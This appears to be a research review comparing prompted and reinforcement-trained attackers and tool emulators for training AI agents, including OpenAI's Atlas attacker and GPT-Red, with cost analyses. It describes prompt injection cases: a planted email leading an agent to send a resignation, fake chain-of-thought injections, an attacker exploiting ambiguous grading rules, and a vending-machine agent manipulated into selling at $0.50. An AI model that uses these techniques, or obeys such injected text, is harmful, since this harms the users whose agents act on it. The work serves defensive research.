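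*GenEnv* trains its simulator with a reward that is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time. Both simulator and agent start from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent trained with this simulator did 12.3% better than the agent in the closest control, where an untrained copy of the simulator wrote new tasks in every epoch. Another control used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, to write a large set of tasks before training began. With 3.3 times as much synthetic data, that agent scored 0.438 on a validation set for tool calls, compared with 0.458 for the agent with the trained simulator. The paper gives no error estimates for either comparison, and a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance.

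The simulator's training is simple enough that a prompt might replace it. GenEnv fine-tunes the simulator only on batches of tasks where the agent's success rate is between 40% and 60%. The reward determines each batch's weight, but the weights vary little over this range. With κ = 10, as in the earlier example, the largest weight is only about 10% more than the smallest. In effect, the simulator learns to imitate the tasks in these batches. A developer could put the same tasks into an untrained simulator's prompt as examples, but GenEnv doesn't include that control.

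Over the first six epochs, the average length of the required answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens, while the agent's success rate rose from 14% towards 50%. The tasks apparently got harder as the agent improved. But the paper splits multi-turn tasks into single steps, so the results don't show whether an agent gets better at recovering from a fault several calls after it occurs.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to simulate users realistically, whereas a tool emulator simulates tools. They trained it on human conversations, people's own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. They then froze the simulator and trained an agent against it with GRPO. For comparison, they trained another agent the same way against a prompted GPT-5.5.

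Both agents were then tested with nine simulated users that had not been used in training either agent. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. It scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. These results are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, because all nine comparisons involve the same two agents.

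Prompted models may be too easy for agents to work with. On τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. With three prompted frontier models as the user, it succeeded in 82% to 84%, because those models are more cooperative and explicit than people. With an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the user, it succeeded in about 49%. With every simulator trained for the role, the agent's success rate was within about ten percentage points of its rate with real people.

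Training helped here without any reward for failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training because the two simulators come from different base models. The right control would have been an agent trained against the untrained Qwen3.5. Phan and colleagues also don't test GPT-5.5 with the 13 habits in its prompt. They cite earlier work in which prompted models exaggerated the habits developers described to them, which is one reason to expect a prompt to fall short.

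Tool emulators could have a similar weakness. A prompted model may return an obvious error message where a real airline server would return an incomplete list of flights. The equivalent of MIMESIS would be an emulator trained on logs of real outages, with no reward for making the agent fail. If an agent trained against it performed as well as one trained against an adversarial emulator, the realistic emulator would be the better choice, because no reward would push it towards a single fault.

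Phan and colleagues improved results further by using information hidden from the agent. After each conversation, another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and writes a short note on how the agent could have responded better. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the agent's response that become more likely given the note. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1. A tool emulator could supply more precise notes because it produces the fault itself. After a failed booking, the note might state that the fare was a week old and that a second search would have shown the current price.

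### Ordinary faults

None of these experiments compares a prompted tool emulator with one rewarded for causing ordinary faults. AgentSafeEvo comes closest, because one of its six attack types is misinformation, defined as false or outdated claims that contain no instruction. A week-old fare would count if the agent paid it without checking. But AgentSafeEvo doesn't separate its results by attack type, so the improvement could come entirely from the other five.

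The benign half of AgentSafeEvo's 12,000 training seeds may be more informative. For these seeds, the attacker must write a safe, consistent task with unchanged tool definitions, but it still receives a higher reward when the agent does badly. It therefore learns to write difficult ordinary tasks, which could explain why the agent improved on ALFWorld and ToolHop. Training on the benign seeds alone would show whether rewarding the attacker for the agent's failures can improve the agent's ordinary competence when there is nothing to refuse.

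CoER's results also suggest that developers could avoid the expense of training an emulator. A developer could have a prompted emulator return a week-old fare to a strong model, keep the runs in which that model searches again and books within €200, and train the flight agent to imitate them. *PALADIN* already trains agents on examples of recovery. If demonstrations help agents handle faults as much as they helped with injections, a trained adversary would justify its expense only by improving on an agent that has already learned from demonstrations.

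A direct comparison would also need more test tasks than ALFWorld provides. In AgentSafeEvo's ALFWorld results, one agent recovers in about 31% of tasks and another in 37%. A researcher would need roughly 1,000 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks. She would also have to train each agent several times, because a larger test set can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

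## Company reports on attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Most co-training experiments so far, including CoER, used agents with fewer than ten billion parameters. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train attackers against the agents it sells, which are far more capable. Its reports show the method working in products, but they include fewer experimental controls than the academic papers.

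### The Atlas attacker

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against this agent. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft using that trace and tries again, often several times, before it settles on a final version.

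The trace gives the attacker much more information than a pass-or-fail score. It includes reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, which is an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent into harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies the company's human testers had not used. In the published example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

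OpenAI quickly added newly discovered attacks to the agent's training. It trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes the attacks that currently work. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. OpenAI also used the traces to identify changes to make outside the model, such as in monitoring. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the update and no comparison with a prompted attacker, so a reader can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI doesn't expect the training to end prompt injection, which it calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

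### How GPT-Red trains

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more general attacker, and a paper followed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play between the attacker and a varied group of defenders, which included past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI adapted most of the training tasks from ones it already used to teach its models to browse, write code, read email or call a developer's functions, giving each a place where an attacker could interfere. A round starts with one task, one defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender upload private data or delete a directory. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original tool reply or file. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes sees the defender's whole run and token probabilities. When the attacker submits a final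 attack, the training code discards the test runs, inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. Reinforcement learning then updates both the attacker and the defender.

The attacker may change a single tool reply or a few unprivileged files. For example, it can rewrite one email, web page or search result, but it can't change how the search tool works or edit the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits and, in some cases, that it keeps the tool's reply format or stays under a certain length. A failure is valid only if the attack obeyed the limits and achieved its assigned goal, and an attack that breaks a rule receives no reward even if it works.

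Defenders have to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. If resisting were enough, the flight agent could learn to ignore every search result.

The checks left some loopholes. In tasks where the defender has to follow written rules, attackers often won by exploiting an ambiguity. One defender had instructions never to output symbols, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese text as a violation. A tool emulator could exploit ambiguity in the same way by returning an arrival time without a time zone. The agent might then fail the grader's test however carefully it read the reply, and it would learn nothing about recovering from faults.

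### Several defenders at once

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. In early self-play runs for GPT-Red with a single defender, the attacker also often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Training only the attacker made it stronger against that one defender, weaker against others and more likely to narrow its attacks in this way. This agrees with what Tava and Liu and colleagues found on small models.

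Adding defenders with different weaknesses helped. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to individual models. Since the defenders were frozen, this suggests that the number of opponents matters separately from whether they adapt.

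Suppose, for example, that one flight agent fails 60% of the time after a week-old fare and 10% of the time after an empty result, and that these rates are reversed for a second agent. An emulator that always returns the week-old fare makes them fail 35% of the time on average. One that identifies the agent before choosing a fault makes them fail 60% of the time, so the plain failure reward favors using both faults. But if both agents were weakest on week-old fares, adding the second agent would not make the faults more varied.

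There is less evidence on how varied GPT-Red's attacks are. Wallace and colleagues judged this by reading the attacks, so there is no figure to compare with Tava's retention scores. They also checked for cycling by testing saved attackers against saved defenders on a task about conflicting instructions. As in AgentSafeEvo, later attackers did better against nearly every defender, old or new.

### Prompted attackers as a baseline

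The paper compares prompted and trained attackers in two ways. One experiment trained defenders against a frozen prompted attacker, a frozen prompted attacker that could test and revise its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The attacks were direct prompt injections, where the hostile text is in a user's or developer's message. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is good evidence that training the attacker produces better training material for defenders, but the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models and the attacks didn't come through tools. Also, the frozen attackers could learn from their attempts only within a task, and the paper doesn't describe giving them a record of what had worked on earlier tasks.

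The other comparison is between two attackers, GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5. Because GPT-Red's training started from GPT-5.5, the comparison comes close to isolating what that training added. Each attacker had ten data-theft tasks to attempt against a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Both could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 was therefore a prompted attacker with a record of its own attempts, a baseline that most of the academic experiments leave out.

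Over three runs each, the two attackers progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Training evidently helped in a way that memory and feedback didn't, at least within the token limit. That limit excludes GPT-Red's training, which took roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. GPT-5.5's safety training may also have held it back. For some other experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker, which avoids that problem.

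Training an emulator would help little if ordinary tool faults resemble the easy tasks. For example, an agent will believe a week-old fare without being persuaded. The harder tasks are a better guide to faults that work only in combination or at a particular moment.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. An agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and placing orders. GPT-Red practiced in a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and canceled another customer's order. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red later found injections that agents copy into their own emails and files, though only with simulated tools.

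### Where the 13% comes from

The most quoted result, from OpenAI's July announcement *GPT-Red* (2026), is that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when attacking GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal rebuild of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and GPT-Red hadn't trained on them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original competition, in which 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each entrant knew the exact action they had to trigger and controlled one piece of outside text, such as a tool reply. To win, they usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing that anything had gone wrong. In some scenarios, prompted language models emulated the tools, but only to provide a setting for the entrants'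 attacks.

No figure in the published results clearly matches the 13% for GPT-5.1. It is higher than the success rates per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, and lower than the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, which was at least 35.1% for every model. The 13% therefore can't mean that people as a group failed in 87% of the scenarios, unless OpenAI rebuilt a very different selection of scenarios.

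The figure is more likely the success rate of a typical human attack. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, and they say that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that entrants submitted for judging succeeded. This fits the same reading but may be a coincidence.

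The gap between 13% and 84% therefore has several causes. GPT-5.5 did much better than the human testers once it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, so access accounts for part of the gap and training for the rest. Human entrants could also test attacks before submitting them, but they didn't see the target's token probabilities. They had less practice on GPT-5.1, which joined the competition late and received the fewest attempts. GPT-Red also had an easier task if OpenAI's version dropped the requirement to hide the attack. Comparing GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red with the same access is a better measure of training's effect, but the press reports left that comparison out.

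GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which the planted text imitates the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI calls it a novel class of direct injection. Wallace and colleagues say that it was new when they found it and that other researchers discovered it around the same time. It was also the most successful strategy in the competition, where nearly 13,900 human submissions used it. Because people found the attack too, it doesn't show that training finds attacks people can't.

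### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its next model. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Attacks | Share that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 100% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | Over 96% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and domains left out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |

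The replayed human attacks are the weakest test, because they were written for older models and couldn't adapt. The last row is the hardest, because it includes the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 had trained only on the less successful half. It also covers coding tasks, which this training left out entirely. Because the attacks were selected this way, failing on up to half of them doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 would fail that often in use.

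The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a failure rate of about 3.8% in the rebuilt competition and notes that an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 32% of the time in ten attempts and 98% of the time in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, so these figures are probably too high. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

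OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, fails one sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier, which it doesn't name. The Hacker News identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 came out in late April, less than three months before the announcement. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying failure rates, because a fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

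None of these comparisons isolates GPT-Red's contribution, because successive models also differ in general ability and in the rest of their training. OpenAI had also trained some of the older models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 had no such training and resisted only 5.2% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, but it is several releases older than GPT-5.6. The comparisons lack the necessary control, a copy of GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a prompted GPT-5.5.

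### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI ran every test in the table on its own model, with attackers or attacks it had chosen. In every row but the first, at least some of the attacks came from GPT-Red, whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on. An agent can resist its own training attackers almost completely and still be vulnerable to a different one, as CoER's final agent was.

Gray Swan's competition is closer to an independent test, although OpenAI employees co-wrote its paper. It covered GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came before this kind of training. Both were already among the more robust models, behind Anthropic's Claude models, so OpenAI wasn't starting from an unusually weak position. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with newer models. They also mention Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan already used to evaluate other companies' models. An attacker like Shade, unconnected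 to GPT-Red, would be a much better test of GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), human testers will continue to cover images and multi-turn attacks. The limited training on multi-turn attacks matters for tool emulators because a real outage can affect several calls in a row, whereas GPT-Red usually changes one reply.

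### Using the same method for tool faults

None of these reports tests an agent on timeouts, missing results or stale data. OpenAI says that the training didn't affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, which is reassuring about side effects but is not evidence that the model got better at handling ordinary faults. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, agents that resisted injections still handled stale data badly.

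OpenAI's method of building tasks would carry over to tool emulators more easily than its results would. A developer could take a normal booking task, pause it at one tool call, let an emulator edit the reply and then resume the agent. But the validity check would need to change. When GPT-Red replaces a document with an image, the image has to preserve the facts that the user needs. If the emulator returns a week-old fare, one of those facts is false, so the check would instead have to confirm that the agent can still find the current price, for example with a second search.

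OpenAI could run a first test without training a new attacker. It could put stale fares and empty results into the slots that GPT-Red uses for its injections, then compare how often GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 recover. If GPT-5.6 did no better than expected from its general improvement, training on planted instructions probably hadn't taught it to handle faults.

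## What each kind of emulator costs

Few developers can afford to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. A small emulator is much cheaper to train and could save money by replacing a large prompted model. Whether it saves money depends on how many replies the developer needs, which prompted model it replaces, and how often the developer has to retrain the emulator.

### The parts of the bill

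If a developer trains the flight agent for 100 steps, with 64 tasks per step, eight attempts per task and ten tool calls per attempt, she needs 51,200 agent runs and 512,000 emulated replies.

Assume that a large prompted model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each call sends it 3,000 tokens of instructions and history and gets 300 tokens back, the price per reply is

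3,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 300 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.009

Replies for the whole project then cost $4,608. Providers usually charge for a model's private reasoning as output, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply would more than double the bill. Real tools can be slow. According to *GTM*, web search services typically take two or three seconds per query and may limit users to 100 queries a minute. At that limit, 512,000 searches would take three and a half days.

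Each agent run also needs a judge. A program that compares the amount paid with the user's limit costs almost nothing. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on replayed world events, reports a cost of less than $50 for over 10,000 language-model judgments, or under half a cent each. At half a cent each, 51,200 judgments would cost $256. But the judge in *FutureSim* only matched answers, and reading a full transcript of tool calls costs more. Wang and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model to judge every run of their 8-billion-parameter agent.

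An emulator that runs on the developer's own hardware uses memory that the agent could otherwise use. Tang and colleagues used four of their eight GPUs for their prompted emulator and limited each batch to 16 tasks because a larger one could have overloaded the emulator's server. Training an emulator takes more memory than running one. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy about 16 gigabytes, but updating all of them with a standard optimizer takes roughly 128 gigabytes, plus memory for the text being processed.

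Finally, people have to check a sample of the failures. In ToolEmu, about three in ten flagged failures were false. Reading 200 transcripts at three minutes each takes ten hours, whichever emulator produced them. With a trained emulator, the developer should do some of this checking before training starts, because the reward will push the emulator towards cases the judge consistently gets wrong. For CoER, Zhang and colleagues had people review the programs that score the runs and prepared a verified reference solution for every task.

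### Agent runs for scoring the emulator

A developer can use a prompted emulator without ever scoring it. To train one, she has to see how the agent copes with its replies, which takes agent runs. If the agent is frozen, these runs teach the agent nothing, so their full cost belongs to the emulator:

training cost = runs × (agent + emulator + judge, per run) + emulator updates

Running the agent can easily account for most of the cost of training an emulator. If training takes 51,200 runs of ten agent turns each, a small agent at $0.0005 per turn adds $256, while a large one at $0.009 per turn adds $4,608. Silent groups, which provide no training signal, increase the number of runs needed. An emulator that breaks the agent 5% of the time learns from only about a third of its groups of eight, so each useful group takes about 24 runs.

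If the attacker is trained first, the agent needs more runs for its own training. Co-training uses the same runs to update both models. Wang and colleagues trained for 120 steps with a batch size of 64, five versions of each task and eight attempts at each version. If the batch size counts seeds, as their description of the algorithm suggests, that makes 307,200 agent runs. All of these runs were available for training the agent, and their average rewards were also used to score the 38,400 versions that the attacker wrote. Training the models one after the other, with as many runs for each, would have taken 614,400 runs.

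Freezing the attacker saves less than one might expect, because the developer still has to run it to write tasks and then run the agent on them. AgentSafeEvo limits the writing by preparing one set of tool replies in advance and using it for eight attempts. An emulator that answered every call live would need more compute, whether or not it was trained, because at ten calls per run it would have to write about three million replies instead of 38,400 tasks.

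Training against historical opponents reduces the saving from co-training. In CoER, 40% of attacked runs pair the current attacker with the current agent, and only these runs train both. For every 100 attacked runs, the agent learns from 75 and the attacker from 65. Training them separately would take 140 runs, so sharing saves about 29% of runs, instead of the half it would save if every run trained both.

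### The break-even point

Training pays for itself once the savings on replies cover its one-off cost. If F is the cost of training, p the price of a reply from the prompted emulator and q the price from the trained one, the break-even number of replies is

N = F / (p − q)

If a small trained emulator costs $0.0005 per reply and $2,000 to train, including the agent runs, it saves $0.0085 per reply over the large prompted model at $0.009 and breaks even after about 235,000 replies. The 100-step project would reach that point before it is half finished, and its total emulator bill would fall from $4,608 to $2,256.

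The result depends heavily on the price of the prompted model. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behavior, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Input cached from an earlier call costs $0.02 per million, but writing new text to the cache costs 25% more than normal input. An emulator can benefit from caching because most of each prompt repeats the previous one. The third row of the table assumes that 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are cached.

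| Prompted emulator | Price per reply | Break-even, replies | Break-even, 100-step projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, assumed price | $0.009 | 235,000 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no caching | $0.00096 | 4.3 million | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly cached input | $0.00054 | 57 million | 112 |
| Small model, same size as the trained one | $0.0005 | Never | Never |

With a cheap model and caching, the prompted emulator costs almost as little as the trained one, and no realistic project would recover the $2,000. The trained emulator's price of $0.0005 is also an assumption, and with prices this close, a small error in either can move the break-even point by millions of replies. Estimating prices from token counts seems reliable enough, since the estimates in *E2SIM* were only about 2% above the actual bills. But developers don't always pay list prices. *FutureSim* ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus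 4.6 on monthly plans of about $220 and estimates that paying per token could have cost around ten times as much.

### Separating size from training

The saving of $0.0085 per reply comes entirely from using a smaller model. The same small model with a good prompt costs just as little per reply and needs no training, so the cost of reinforcement learning is justified only if it produces better faults.

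A small prompted emulator may be good enough. Tang and colleagues improved agents with an 8-billion-parameter emulator whose weights never changed. Li and colleagues trained agents on 15,000 conversations written by GPT-5 and on 15,000 written by o4-mini, a smaller model, and the resulting agents performed about equally well on most tasks. But neither group asked its emulator for deliberate faults, and Tang and colleagues mostly emulated tools whose results don't depend on earlier calls. They say it is still unknown whether language models can adequately emulate tools such as flight booking, where a booking has to change what later calls return.

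If a small model can't write good faults from a prompt alone, a developer can train it without reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter simulator in *GTM* learned by imitating tool replies that a language model generated. The developer could similarly prompt a large model to write several thousand faults, then fine-tune the small model on them. This requires no agent runs, because nobody has to score the faults. A fair test of reinforcement learning would compare the reinforcement-trained emulator with both this fine-tuned model and the large prompted one.

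A developer may also have to pay the $2,000 more than once. Once the agent has learned to check dates, an emulator that relies on week-old fares may need retraining. In the 100-step project, she could train the emulator twice and still spend $352 less than with the large prompted model. With a third training, she would spend $1,648 more. Later rounds could cost less if they start from the previous emulator, and AgentSafeEvo's attacker improved against models it hadn't trained on, so not every change to the agent requires retraining. With a prompted emulator, she only has to update the notes in its prompt.

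### Cost per distinct fault

A low price per reply helps little if the replies keep causing the same failure. Suppose a developer wants at least 50 agent failures from each of the four faults in the flight-search example, perhaps to build a balanced training set. With the untrained emulator, the empty result causes the fewest failures, in 6% of runs, so she would need about 830 runs on average. After training with β = 0.1, rate-limit errors cause the fewest, in only 0.75% of runs, so she would need about 6,700.

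The table assumes that the agent costs $0.09 per run, that each run needs ten emulated replies, and that both prompted emulators return the same mixture of faults. It leaves out the cost of training.

| Emulator | Cost per run | Runs that fail | Cost per failure | Cost of 50 failures from every fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, prompted | $0.18 | 33% | $0.55 | $150 |
| Small, prompted | $0.095 | 33% | $0.29 | $79 |
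| Small, trained | $0.095 | 52% | $0.18 | $635 |

The trained emulator has the lowest cost per failure, but collecting a complete set of failures costs far more with it than with any other emulator. Most of the difference comes from agent runs. Excluding those, the emulator's replies would cost $33 for the trained emulator and $75 for the large prompted one. Drawing the fault type from a list before each run would remove the trained emulator's disadvantage, because it would no longer produce too few rate-limit errors.

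In Tava's first study of jailbreaks, by contrast, the three runs produced 541 successful attacks over the first three attacker updates and 5,616 over the last three, from the same number of attempts. Hypothetical framing came to account for much of the total, but the number of successes rose for five of the seven strategies. Role play's share of successes fell from 3.9% to 2.2%, for example, but its number of successes rose from about 21 to about 124. Obfuscation stayed in single figures, and false claims of authority fell from about four successes to at most two.

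Training therefore reduced the number of runs needed to find most strategies, because the success rate rose about tenfold even as the mix of strategies narrowed. These counts exaggerate the gain somewhat, since near-duplicates rose from under 5% of the attacks on a request to between 13% and 21%. The flight-search emulator has much less room to improve because it already makes the agent fail in a third of runs. As a rule, training reduces the runs needed to find a particular fault only if the number of failures rises by a larger factor than that fault's share of them falls. Training will often not meet this condition for ordinary tool faults if prompted emulators already cause them easily.

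### Reported compute budgets

The published budgets vary too much to show what training adds.

| Experiment | Emulator or attacker | Hardware | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, prompted | 8 H20 GPUs | 25,600 agent runs |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, trained | 4 GPUs per role | 307,200 agent runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 billion parameters, trained | 56 GPUs | 430 steps to the selected agent |
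| Tava | 14 billion parameters, trained | 1 A100 GPU per job | 36,864 attacks per run |

Tava's budget looks modest partly because each attack needs only one answer of at most 600 tokens, while a response in AgentSafeEvo can run to 16,384. Tava also trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the full models. This let a 14-billion-parameter attacker train on one GPU. Even so, Tava stopped after 24 updates, partly because of its budget. An emulator trained on the same number of attempts would need 36,864 complete agent runs, or about 370,000 tool calls at ten calls per run.

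CoER used the most hardware by far. Of its 56 GPUs, eight trained the attacker, eight trained the agent and 40 generated the runs. Sixteen of those 40, more than a quarter of all 56, ran past versions of the attacker and agent. Preparing the attacker and fine-tuning the final agent each took another 16 GPUs, at separate times. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the $2,000 assumed for training an emulator would pay for five days on eight GPUs but less than 18 hours on CoER's 56.

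The choice of algorithm can also affect how long each training step takes. Zhang and colleagues found that a GRPO step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step on the same GPUs and with the same fixed templates. CoER's PPO runs each task once instead of in groups, but it also has to train a second network for each role to predict the reward. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm takes less time to reach a given level of performance.

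These papers don't report enough to work out the price of a trained attacker. Wang and colleagues' table of settings lists the number of GPUs but not their type or running time. Tava's lists the type but not the hours, and Zhang and colleagues state that they don't report the total cost of online training or of generating the teachers' demonstrations. To compare the costs of trained and prompted emulators, researchers would need to publish the number of agent runs, the tokens each model used and the GPU hours, with the emulator's share listed separately.
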